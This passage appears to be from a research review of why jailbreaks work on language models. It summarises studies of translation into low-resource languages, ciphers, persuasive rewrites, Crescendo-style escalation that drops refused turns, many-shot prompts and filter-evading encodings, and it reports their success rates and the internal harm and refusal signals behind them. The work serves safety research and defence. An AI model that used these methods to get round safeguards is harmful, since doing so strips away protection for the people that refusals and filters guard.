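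The model made the connection only when it restated the task at the start of its explanation. The features for making a bomb were then about 80% as active as on the plain request, yet the chance of an immediate refusal was only about 5%. One word later, the model still backed out in about 30% of continuations. Once it had named an ingredient, grammar and consistency almost always kept it going until the end of the clause or sentence. At the start of the next sentence, the harm features combined with features that mark a new sentence, and the model wrote "However" and refused.

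The disguise therefore worked in two stages. At first the model didn't recognise the request. By the time it did, it was already partway through an answer, much as it would be after a forced opening. A single harm score for the whole exchange would have hidden this change.

The trace covers one prompt, which was only partly effective, in a model that is now old. The graphs show which features were active but not why the others stayed inactive. The new-sentence features also seemed to work largely by changing where the model attended, which the graphs don't capture.

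### Does refusal carry over between languages?

Languages allow a better test of whether refusal training works on unfamiliar text, because a model may understand a language reasonably well after seeing few refusals in it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages. When they removed the refusal direction computed from English prompts, models complied with far more harmful requests in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, raising compliance to around 90% or more in most languages. These models evidently use much the same refusal mechanism in all the languages tested.

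To explain why some languages still get past it, Wang and colleagues measured how clearly the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests separated. For each request, they calculated a silhouette score:

score = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

Here a is a request's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to those in the other group. An average score near 1 means the two clusters are tight and far apart, and an average near 0 means they overlap. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

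| Language | Complied with harmful requests | Average silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that poor separation is a key reason why translated requests succeed. This fits the difference between English and the other languages, but not the differences among the other languages. Yoruba had a higher separation score than German, yet Llama complied with harmful requests in Yoruba more than 20 times as often. They attribute Yoruba's score to a compact cluster of harmful requests. If they are right, the score is a poor measure of separation.

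Wang and colleagues also took these measurements just before the reply, where hidden states largely reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Poor separation there could simply reflect the absence of a refusal. They acknowledge that the model has to recognise harm earlier, and that their analysis covers only the later step.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tests more directly whether models recognise harm, using 23 languages. A harmfulness direction computed from languages with plentiful training text still separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages, which have little training text, even where refusal failed. Removing the direction reduced refusal, and adding it restored refusal in many of these languages. This is the best evidence that a model can recognise harm in an unfamiliar form and still not refuse.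 It rules out a complete absence of harm information, but the signal may still be weaker than in English.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated Wang and colleagues' experiment on Qwen 2.5 14B with three more languages. Compliance here means any reply that a judge model didn't class as a refusal.

| Language | Compliance, unaltered model | English refusal direction removed | English refusal direction added |
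|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 99.8% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 98% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 99% | 43% |

Adding the English refusal direction produced many refusals in Bashkir and Tajik, so the model can refuse in these languages but usually doesn't. This is consistent with a gap in refusal training, but it doesn't show that the model detected that the requests were harmful, because adding a refusal direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

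Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik prompts worked much less well. Ivanova compared them using the share of the possible increase in compliance that each one achieved:

effect = (compliance after removal − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

This adjusts for languages in which the model already complied with nearly everything. Removing the Bashkir direction barely changed compliance with English requests, which rose from 4.9% to 5.9%. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably control refusal in any language. That seems too strong for Tajik, because removing its direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, an effect of about 0.63.

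The high compliance rates may also overstate how much harmful help the model gave, because confused or irrelevant replies can count as compliance. *TukaBench* (2026), a test of jailbreaks in African languages, counts such replies separately, as deflections. Switching from English to these languages mainly increased deflections, while harmful answers increased in some models and held steady or fell in others. Among the African languages written in the Latin alphabet, models generally gave fewer harmful answers and deflections in those with more training text.

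Translation alone now rarely works on leading models. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), only a DeepSeek model gave harmful replies to more than 10% of translated requests (17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili). Language affected how often replies were irrelevant or nonsensical, but had no clear effect on whether they were harmful. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) also found that language had little effect on multi-turn attacks on agents. The newer models may have had more safety training in these languages, or they may understand them better. The success rates are consistent with both explanations.

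### Filters that can't read what the model can

Many companies also screen requests with a separate, often smaller model. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (*Unread or Unenforced?*, 2026) tested whether two open filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, fail to read disguised requests or read them and let them through. They trained probes on plain requests, then applied the probes to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in 19 disguises.

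At first, the probe readings suggested that the filters represented harm in far more disguised requests than they blocked. The readings passed a standard significance test for 17 disguises in Llama Guard and 12 in WildGuard. For one cipher that shifts the alphabet, Llama Guard appeared to represent the harm in 77 of 100 requests but blocked none of them. However, Llama Guard's base model couldn't decode that cipher at all.

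The probes had been picking up other cues. Harmful and harmless requests differed in length even after encoding, and some disguises left a request recognisable enough for a probe to identify it from its training set. After Zhang and colleagues controlled for both, usable readings remained for only three disguises in Llama Guard and four in WildGuard, none of them a real cipher. Anyone who probes a model's response to encoded text needs similar controls.

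One result held up for both filters, which sometimes represented the harm in a request and passed it anyway. When invisible characters separated the letters of harmful requests, the filters blocked most of them, but this failure occurred in 8 of 100 cases for Llama Guard and 7 of 100 for WildGuard. The filters blocked at most 2 in 100 requests written in real ciphers. Zhang and colleagues treat the cipher cases as unmeasured, because a probe that finds nothing doesn't prove that the filter failed to decode the request.

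Attackers can also exploit a filter that is less capable than the model behind it. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Fairoze and colleagues, who wrote prompts that a fast filter can't decipher but the larger model can. These prompts defeated four commercial systems and 14 open filters. The claim that only the filter is fooled is true here by design, but it doesn't explain why the model would then answer.

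### How much answer quality a disguise costs

If disguises worked because models only half understood them, the answers should be poor. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, proposed a way to measure this. The quality of a harmful answer is hard to judge, so they made models refuse ordinary maths and biology questions, used jailbreaks to get answers, and checked those answers against the known solutions. They define the jailbreak tax as

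tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

and count only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of school maths problems. An attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request had a tax of up to 91%, which would leave accuracy at about 8%. Translating the hardest competition problems cost more than 40% of the model's accuracy. Some other jailbreaks cost almost nothing, so the loss came from particular attacks and not from switching off refusal.

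Unlike the eight attacks in that study, most of those in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* used ciphers. On harmless biology and other science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible. In transcripts from three Claude models, how well a model decoded the text had a correlation of 0.79 with how accurately it answered. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

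Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from greater ability when they compared Llama models of three sizes. The results may differ because the studies used different attacks. A better model can decode a cipher more accurately, but it can't recover details that a rewritten question has left out.

A model can understand a question and still answer it poorly. The Claude paper cites Guo and colleagues, who found that models could translate a cipher accurately but struggled to reason in it. In the Claude tests, accuracy also fell more on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning (21.8%) than on the one that needed the least (12.0%).

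### Where mismatched generalization holds up

The best evidence for mismatched generalization comes from rare languages. Models have a refusal mechanism that works across languages, and they often represent the harm in a translated request, but that representation doesn't reliably activate the mechanism. This failure is more specific than the one the original hypothesis described, because the model's recognition of harm generalizes further than its refusals do.

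The hypothesis explains less about ciphers than its popularity suggests. In small open models, many encoded requests fail because the model can't read them, so a gap in safety training isn't needed to explain those failures. The strongest models can read most of the ciphers in the Claude tests, so inability to decode can't explain a successful jailbreak with those ciphers. But the tests used harmless questions and measured accuracy separately from whether an attack got past the model's safeguards, so they don't show whether Opus would refuse harmful requests in the ciphers it reads well.

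In intermediate cases, a model may understand a request well enough to answer it but not well enough, or not soon enough, to refuse. The traced jailbreak is the clearest example. This problem may need a different remedy from a gap in training coverage. Extra examples of refusals in a cipher could teach a model to refuse requests it already represents as harmful, but they may do little if the model works out the request's meaning only while answering.

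To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a model that can read a range of ciphers without special training. They could measure its harm signal at the end of each request and its refusal signal just before the reply, then check whether the reply gave harmful help. If the harm signal stayed high as the ciphers became harder and only the refusal signal fell, the cause would be a gap in refusal training. If both fell while the answers remained accurate, the model would be failing to recognise harm in text it could otherwise use. Researchers have not yet run this experiment on ciphers, and Zhang and colleagues' false readings show how easily a probe could produce a wrong result.

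## Persuasion and gradual escalation

A persuasive prompt leaves the request readable, unlike a cipher, and adds reasons to answer, such as an emergency or an expert's approval. Other attackers begin a conversation with a modest request and ask for more each time. The folk theory is that attackers can persuade a model or wear down its resistance, as they might with a person.

A model that first refused a request might later answer because it was persuaded, meaning its judgement of the request's harm has changed, or because it was worn down, meaning its refusal has weakened. It might also be continuing a pattern in the text, much as it continues a reply whose opening words an attacker has forced. An attacker can't tell which of these happened, because the model answers in every case.

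| Mechanism | Harm signal | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Changed judgement of harm | Falls | Good reasons work better than irrelevant ones. |
| Weakened refusal | Stays high | Restoring the refusal signal brings back refusal. |
| Imitation of a pattern | May stay high or fall | More examples of compliance strengthen the effect, and examples of refusal reverse it. |

### Persuasion in a single message

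*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether techniques for persuading people also work on language models. The researchers collected 40 techniques, such as logical appeals, compliments and threats, from psychology, marketing and other fields, and trained GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests using them. A GPT-4 judge scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. Within ten trials, the method succeeded on more than 92% of requests against Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

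This shows that the techniques help attackers, but not that they persuade the model. Adding an expert's endorsement also makes the request longer and changes its wording, and either change alone could make the model less likely to refuse. The labels are debatable too, since Zeng and colleagues class the dead-grandmother prompt as an emotional appeal, when it could be classed as distraction.

Those three models are long out of date, but persuasive rewrites also work on somewhat newer ones. In *HARC*'s tests, the rewrites succeeded on 66% of harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 73% to Qwen 2.5 7B, both from 2024. Further training on refusals cut these rates to 4% and 28%, but more than doubled how often the models refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

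Zhao and colleagues examined models' hidden states during three kinds of successful jailbreak: optimised suffixes, fixed templates and persuasive rewrites. Their Latent Guard detector flags a prompt when its hidden states are closer to those of harmful requests than to those of harmless ones. Using Qwen2's hidden states, it detected 75% of the persuasive prompts, compared with only 17.8% for the filter Llama Guard 3.

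Three quarters of the hidden states stayed on the harmful side, although Qwen2 had answered the requests. In most of these cases, then, the rewrites probably didn't convince the model that the requests were harmless. If they had, most of the hidden states should have moved to the harmless side, and the detector should have missed them. Llama Guard's low score shows that persuasive wording can get requests past a filter, but it isn't evidence about how Qwen2 represented them.

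The detector gives only a yes or no, so it could miss a partial change in the model's judgement. Suppose plain harmful requests score 10 on a scale of harm, harmless ones score 0, and the detector labels anything above 5 as harmful. If persuasion lowered a request's score from 10 to 6, the detector would still label it harmful. Persuasion may also have fully changed the model's judgement in the quarter of cases that the detector missed.

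Another possibility is that the detector was responding to the topic. Researchers could check this by testing it on harmless messages that discuss the same topics and use the same appeals. This check is important because Mishra and colleagues found that misleading wording often fooled the same detector.

Gentler wording alone doesn't seem to be enough to jailbreak a model. When Kwon removed alarming words from harmful requests, the smallest Qwen model still refused all of them, and its average harm score stayed at 0.98. But *HARC* reports a lower harm signal for prompts that another model had refined, so some rewrites seem to change how a model represents the request.

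### Escalating conversations

Much of the research on escalation uses Crescendo, a method that begins with innocent-looking questions and builds on the model's own answers. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Llama 3 8B and on a version given extra training, called "circuit breakers", that disrupts the model's hidden states when it starts to produce harmful content. In earlier tests, a range of single-message attacks had succeeded an average of 3.8% of the time against circuit breakers. Crescendo succeeded 54% of the time against the protected model and 64% against the original.

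To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues took five successful jailbreak conversations and varied how much of each one the model saw before the final harmful reply, which they kept the same. They used a classifier trained on hidden states from ordinary harmful and harmless replies to measure the share of the final reply's tokens that it classified as harmful. This share generally fell as the model saw more of the conversation, and it was much higher when a plain harmful request replaced the conversation. Because the reply's wording never changed, the difference must come from the text before it.

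Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that no single message contains explicit harm, so the model stays in a "benign" region until it has given the attacker what they wanted. This is closer to persuading the model than to wearing it down. But the largest drop usually came from restoring just one earlier exchange, which doesn't look like slow persuasion. The last message may also make little sense by itself, so part of the drop could come from giving the model a coherent lead-up to the reply. The researchers also warn that their classifier, trained on single exchanges, may have detected some difference other than harmfulness.

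In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) conclude instead that multi-turn attacks don't work by hiding harm from the model. They studied Crescendo and two other multi-turn methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and measured hidden states at the end of the attacker's messages rather than in the reply. They computed several harmfulness directions and tested how well each separated attacks from harmless conversations. Separation improved as the conversations went on and was generally best when the model saw the whole history.

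Both results could be right. The direction that separated the conversations best came from the final turns of multi-turn attacks, and directions computed from plain requests were less reliable. A model might therefore represent a long conversation as harmful in a way that a classifier trained on single exchanges would not detect. Directions computed from the three attack methods also differed considerably from one another.

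But even a weak harm signal can separate attacks from harmless conversations. Suppose plain harmful requests score 10, the last messages of attacks score 3, and harmless conversations score 1. The scores would separate the attacks from the harmless conversations perfectly, yet the signal in the attacks might be too weak to trigger a refusal. Husieva and Alvarez also point out that later messages may be more explicit, which could explain the improvement even if the earlier conversation had dampened the model's response to harm. Differences in topic may also have made the conversations easier to separate, since the harmful and harmless test goals weren't matched. One harmless goal, for example, was to get the location of the Hollywood Walk of Fame.

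There is less evidence about refusal in these conversations. Husieva and Alvarez used the difference between successful and failed attacks as a stand-in for a refusal direction, and found it only weakly aligned with the harmfulness directions. They didn't intervene on either, so their study doesn't show that a falling refusal signal causes the attacks to succeed.

*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* offers some evidence that harm signals survive jailbreaks. Its probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with up to 99% accuracy before the model replied, including when the model went on to comply. Multi-turn jailbreaks made up only one of several test sets, so the 99% figure may not apply to them.

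A better test would use one harmfulness direction to score both the attacker's last message and a plain version of the same request, then repeat this after a harmless conversation of equal length. If the score fell after the attack but not after the harmless conversation, that would be good evidence that the model's judgement had changed.

### Prompts full of examples

An attacker can also fill a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and put the real question at the end. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) found that five such exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently.

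They attribute this to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. For instance, after seeing several English sentences with French translations, a model will usually translate the next one. Similarly, the harmful examples would show the model a task in which the assistant answers every request.

The effect of adding examples followed a power law:

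−log P = C × n^(−α) + K

Here P is the probability of the harmful reply and n is the number of examples. C sets how unlikely the reply is at the start, α sets how quickly the model learns from examples, and K is a limit that more examples can't overcome. The researchers averaged −log P over many requests, so P is best understood as a typical probability.

Suppose C is 6, α is 0.5 and K is 0. Each fourfold increase in the number of examples then halves −log P:

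| Examples | −log P | P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 3 | 5% |
| 16 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 64 | 0.75 | 47% |
| 256 | 0.375 | 69% |

Standard safety training made harmful replies less likely at the start, but it didn't reduce α. If training doubled C to 12 in this example, an attacker would need 1,024 examples instead of 256 to reach 69%. Training therefore increases the number of examples the attack needs but doesn't prevent it. Schaeffer, one of the researchers, wrote that the team had more success modifying the prompt, which in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

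The main evidence for the in-context learning account is that harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve. Larger models also learned faster from the harmful examples, as they do on many ordinary tasks. But different mechanisms can produce similar curves, and Anil and colleagues call the match only "some evidence".

In their experiments with different topics, examples about discrimination alone didn't make Claude answer requests about deception, but a varied set that left out deception worked as well as examples of deception. The model seems to have generalised from the varied examples to answering other kinds of harmful questions. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) similarly describes the attack as the continuation of a pattern.

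An attack that relies on imitation may also cause some role confusion. When Anil and colleagues replaced the usual user and assistant labels in the examples with other labels, the attack still worked, and over many examples the hidden states of the new labels came to resemble those of the real ones.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that the examples might not need to be harmful. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful exchanges, harmless exchanges, ordinary prose or meaningless text, and tested Llama and Qwen models on 50 clearly harmful requests. Prompt length mattered more than the number of examples. In the Llama models, harmless exchanges worked at least as well as harmful ones, and meaningless text was often just as effective.

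Imitation can't explain the effect of meaningless prose, which lacks the pattern found even in harmless exchanges, where the assistant answers every question. With many kinds of example, the success rate peaked at about 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length, rather than climbing steadily as a power law would suggest.

However, these results depend partly on another jailbreak, because Kim and colleagues began most of the prompts with a malicious instruction. When the prompts began with a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. The filler may therefore have strengthened an attack that was already present, possibly by weakening refusal, as the neutral instructions did in *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*

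In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples. With more examples, the hidden state at the final token moved steadily from the region of harmful prompts to that of harmless ones.

This could equally be a gradual change of judgement or a gradual loss of refusal, because the hidden state at the prompt's final token can reflect either. Chen and colleagues also varied only the number of harmful examples, so their results don't show whether meaningless text of the same length would move the hidden state too. Kim and colleagues' results are a reason to test this.

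Chen and colleagues argue that reading the examples is like briefly fine-tuning the model on them. In simplified form,

shift in hidden state ≈ (η / N) × (sum of the pushes from N examples)

where η is the size of the training step and each push is the change that fine-tuning on one example would cause. The formula divides by N, so if every example pushed equally hard, 16 of them would move the hidden state no further than one. It can explain the growing drift only if η or the pushes grow with the number of examples. The derivation also begins by treating the examples as a small change to the model's parameters, which is what it needs to establish.

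Their defence provides better evidence about the mechanism. They added one more example after the attacker's request, this time of a harmful question being refused. The attack success rate on Llama fell from 63.5% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests barely changed. When they put the same example at the beginning of the prompt, the success rate fell only to 58.0%.

Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the added refusal can't have changed the hidden states at the request. It must have acted on later tokens, and the simplest explanation is that the model imitated the most recent example. But the same addition also reduced Crescendo's success from 77% to zero, so it may make refusal more likely in general, not just counteract a pattern of harmful answers.

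Later commercial models resisted long lists of examples better than gradual escalation. Chen and colleagues used HarmBench to test both attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of which is still current. A list of 32 examples worked about 10% of the time on both models, while Crescendo, which escalates gradually, worked 46% of the time on GPT-4o and 57% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Where the comparison with people misleads

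When a model refuses a message, Crescendo removes that message from the conversation and tries a different one. The model therefore often has no record of its refusals, whereas a person who gives in after the tenth request remembers refusing the first nine. The conversation it receives shows only cooperation. An attacker who seems to be wearing a model down can therefore be searching for messages that it will answer.

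People may also agree to a large request to stay consistent with having agreed to a small one. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested something similar by pasting a whole Crescendo conversation into one user message, so that the earlier answers no longer carried the assistant's label. The share of the final reply that looked harmful was almost the same, and the attack generally still worked. Blocking the model's access to its earlier answers made the final reply look more harmful in some conversations but had little effect in others. So the content of the earlier answers sometimes matters, but who gave them doesn't seem to. This result comes from only five conversations. Husieva and Alvarez generally found weaker separation when they merged the turns, so turn structure may affect other measurements.

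Human persuasion might still be a useful guide to which prompts will work. Models learn from text in which people respond to flattery, authority and distress, so they may reproduce those responses without evaluating the reasons given. Ye and colleagues found that absurd justifications in forged reasoning worked almost as well as plausible ones. Researchers could test persuasive prompts the same way, replacing the reasons with irrelevant ones while keeping the tone and length. If those prompts worked just as well, something other than the argument itself would be making the model comply.

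## Do different jailbreaks share one mechanism?

Most of the studies described so far examined one kind of jailbreak each, using different models, requests and measurements, so an apparent difference between role-play and ciphers could come from the experiments rather than the jailbreaks. A few researchers have tested many techniques on the same models. Their results matter for defence because if jailbreaks shared one mechanism, developers could block techniques that attackers haven't invented yet.

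### Predicting success with an unfamiliar technique

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 jailbreak techniques to 300 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Most techniques rarely worked. The median success rate, as scored by HarmBench's automated judge, was 2% to 10% in four of the models and 26% in the fifth, Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety training.

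The researchers then trained probes on the hidden states at a prompt's last token to predict whether the jailbreak would succeed. Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On new prompts that used techniques included in the training data, the probes' accuracy was above 80% in three models and at least 70% in the other two.

Kirch and colleagues tested whether probes work on jailbreak techniques they weren't trained on. They took the ten most successful techniques, trained probes on nine and tested them on the tenth, repeating this with each technique left out in turn. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. The probes worked well on the omitted technique only in Ministral. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

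The high accuracy on familiar techniques may have little to do with why jailbreaks work. Suppose one technique succeeds on 80 of 100 requests and another on 20 of 100. A probe that detected only which technique was used could predict success for every prompt using the first and failure for every prompt using the second, and it would be right 80% of the time. But it would have no basis for predicting whether a third technique would succeed.

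Successful examples were also scarce. The best technique against Llama 3.2 3B worked on 42 of 300 requests (14%), so nine techniques could yield at most 378 successes for training. Attacks worked most often on Ministral, which could yield far more. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have missed universal features.

The probes had nevertheless found something that affects behaviour. Pushing hidden states towards what a probe associated with success made the models comply with more plain harmful requests, and pushing them the other way reduced compliance. This worked best with nonlinear probes, which can respond to combinations of features, so a single direction may miss part of what affects compliance.

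### Using one jailbreak's effect to counter another

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, although both studies drew many of their techniques from Wei and colleagues. They tested 26 techniques on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each effective technique, they calculated a "jailbreak vector", the average change it makes to the hidden state at the end of a request:

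v = mean of (hidden state with the jailbreak − hidden state of the same request asked plainly)

If two techniques change the model in the same way, subtracting the vector for one should also undo the other. Ball and colleagues tested this on prompts that had already worked, so attack success started at 100%. The table shows the average success rate after subtraction in the four models that were easiest to jailbreak. For the third column, they first removed the part of each vector that lay along a harmfulness direction.

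| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Harmfulness part removed first | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

Even the vector from a nonsense suffix countered persona prompts and other readable jailbreaks. Vectors for different techniques had an average cosine similarity of 0.49 to 0.66, depending on the model. Three Llama models that were harder to jailbreak gave similar results, on 37 to 50 examples each.

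But a vector could counter every jailbreak without acting on the mechanism behind any of them. Subtracting it may simply make the model refuse, which would stop a jailbreak however it worked. The random vectors control only for general disruption, so ruling this out would also require testing whether the model refuses harmless requests. Ball and colleagues measured side effects with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and left other benchmarks to later work. Accuracy fell most, by 16 percentage points, in Qwen, the model in which the vectors had stopped almost every jailbreak.

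Ball and colleagues suggest that much of the shared effect is a weaker perception of harm, since most of the vectors countered far fewer jailbreaks without their harmfulness component. Even without that component, the vectors did better than random ones, so they have something else in common too.

The harmfulness direction may also encode refusal. The researchers validated it by showing that adding it made models refuse harmless questions, but refusal directions pass the same test. When they averaged over all the tokens of the request instead of using only its end, the jailbreaks lowered measured harmfulness by less in three of the four models.

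The size of the reduction didn't predict success either. Asking for the answer as a poem lowered the harm reading more than most techniques did, but it worked on only 30% to 63% of requests. One persona prompt lowered the reading less in Qwen but worked on 96% of requests.

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports a related result for a model that processes images and text. A direction computed from jailbreaks about one category of harm also reduced attack success in four other categories. This tested transfer between topics, though, so different jailbreak techniques could still work through different mechanisms.

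### How both results can be true

Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones, while Ball and colleagues compared jailbroken requests with plain ones. An effect that all jailbreaks share could clearly distinguish them from plain requests but barely distinguish successful jailbreaks from failed ones.

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. The model refuses whenever the first is above 5, and the second reflects the prompt's style.

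| Harmful request | Hidden state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | (20, 0) | Refusal |
| In a role-play | (4, 9) | Answer |
| In a weaker role-play | (6, 1) | Refusal |
| Disguised as code | (4, −9) | Answer |
| In a weaker code disguise | (6, −1) | Refusal |

The vectors for the successful jailbreaks are (−16, 9) for role-play and (−16, −9) for code, and their cosine similarity is 0.52. Subtracting the role-play vector from the successful code prompt gives (20, −18), so the model refuses.

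A probe trained on the two role-play prompts would rely mostly on the style number, which differs by 8 between them, while the number that controls refusal differs by only 2. It would learn that a high style number means success, so it would rate the failed code prompt as more likely to succeed than the one that worked. The probe wouldn't generalize from role-play to code, even though both techniques work by lowering the number that controls refusal.

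Real models may not work like this, but the example shows that the two sets of findings are compatible. The choice of models may also explain part of the difference. Ball and colleagues' main results come from models that are easy to jailbreak, and the one model in which Kirch and colleagues' probes carried over well was also easy to jailbreak.

### Separating harm from refusal

A jailbreak vector can't show whether a technique has weakened the model's perception of harm, its refusal or both. The researchers behind *HARC* separated these by giving each prompt two readings. The harm reading measures how closely the hidden state at the end of the request aligns with the harmfulness direction. The refusal reading does the same for the refusal direction, just before the reply. These are the patterns for successful jailbreaks in a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B:

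| Prompt | Harm reading | Refusal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High |
| Harmless request | Low | Low |
| Persona prompt (DAN) | High | Low |
| Prompt refined by another model | Below harmless requests | High |
| Request disguised as code | Low | Low |

The persona result agrees with the component tests of role-play, in which the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. With the code disguise, however, Llama apparently didn't recognise the harm before it replied.

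The refined prompts are harder to explain. Llama answered them even though the refusal reading was high, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction before the reply.

The patterns were less distinct in Qwen 2.5 7B, where persona prompts and refined prompts both had moderate to high readings on both measures. The study tested only one attack of each type, so the differences may not apply to personas, rewriting and disguises in general. The directions came from harmful commands and ordinary chat prompts. Code resembles neither, so its low harm reading may be partly due to its format.

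The harm reading rose again once the models began to answer. It reached about the level of other harmful answers for persona and refined prompts, but only partway to that level for code prompts. The traced bomb jailbreak showed a similar delay. But the researchers took each reading at the token where it peaked for that type of prompt, which makes the recovery look larger than an average would.

If jailbreaks work by breaking the link between recognising harm and refusing, strengthening that link should stop them. *HARC* trains the model so that the harm and refusal readings rise together on harmful requests, before and during the reply. The table compares this training with ordinary refusal training on the same data in Llama. The last row shows how often the model refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

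| Test | Original model | Refusal training | *HARC* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined prompts, attack success | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Persuasive rewrites, attack success | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Nested fiction, attack success | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Code disguise, attack success | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |

Ordinary refusal training did about as well as *HARC* against refined prompts and persuasive rewrites, so the drop in those attacks' success is weak evidence about the link. *HARC*'s clearer advantage was that the model refused fewer harmless requests. Neither method did much against harmful requests disguised as code. The researchers explain that their method amplifies an existing harm signal, and the code prompts produced very little of one. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the same training cut the code attack's success from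 69% to 24%, perhaps because code prompts produce a stronger harm signal in a larger model.

### Refusals that come first and then fail

He, Wang and colleagues, in *JailbreakScope* (2026), tracked seven techniques through the replies of five older Llama and Vicuna models. They looked for components that directly favoured a refusal word over an agreeing one:

refusal score = (contribution to a word such as "Sorry") − (contribution to a word such as "Sure")

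In Llama 2 7B, one attention head contributed most to refusing harmful requests and another to agreeing to harmless ones. The table shows how active these heads were under each jailbreak technique. A value of 1 is the refusal head's normal level on harmful requests and the agreement head's normal level on harmless ones.

| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
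| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Request rewritten and nested in a task (ReNeLLM) | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Code-based disguise (CodeChameleon) | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Prompt refined by another model (PAIR) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Evolved prompt (AutoDAN) | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Evolved prompt (GPTFuzz) | 0.28 | 0.07 |

The measured effects varied between jailbreaks, although the researchers conclude that all of them suppress refusal components and enhance agreement components. Nested fiction almost stopped the refusal head from activating, but optimised suffixes and refined prompts did not weaken it. Evolved prompts barely activated the agreement head. Arditi and colleagues had found that a suffix weakened the heads responsible for refusal in a small Qwen model, so even one technique may work differently in different models.

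In all five models, techniques that changed these heads more also tended to make a probe rate the prompt as safer, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. Some correlation is expected because the researchers used the probes' directions to choose the refusal and agreement words, and because each head adds its output to the hidden states that later layers receive.

Some replies began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. In one example with an evolved prompt, the refusal head was active during the opening apology, then its activity fell and the model began to help. The head is also most active early in an ordinary refusal, so the drop alone doesn't explain why the model switched from refusing to helping.

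An April 2025 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, suggests that such a change might happen at the start of a new sentence. In the case it describes, the opening words of a refusal put pressure on the model to keep refusing until the sentence ends. That pressure may ease at the next sentence, giving the model a chance to switch from refusing to helping, the reverse of the switch in the bomb example.

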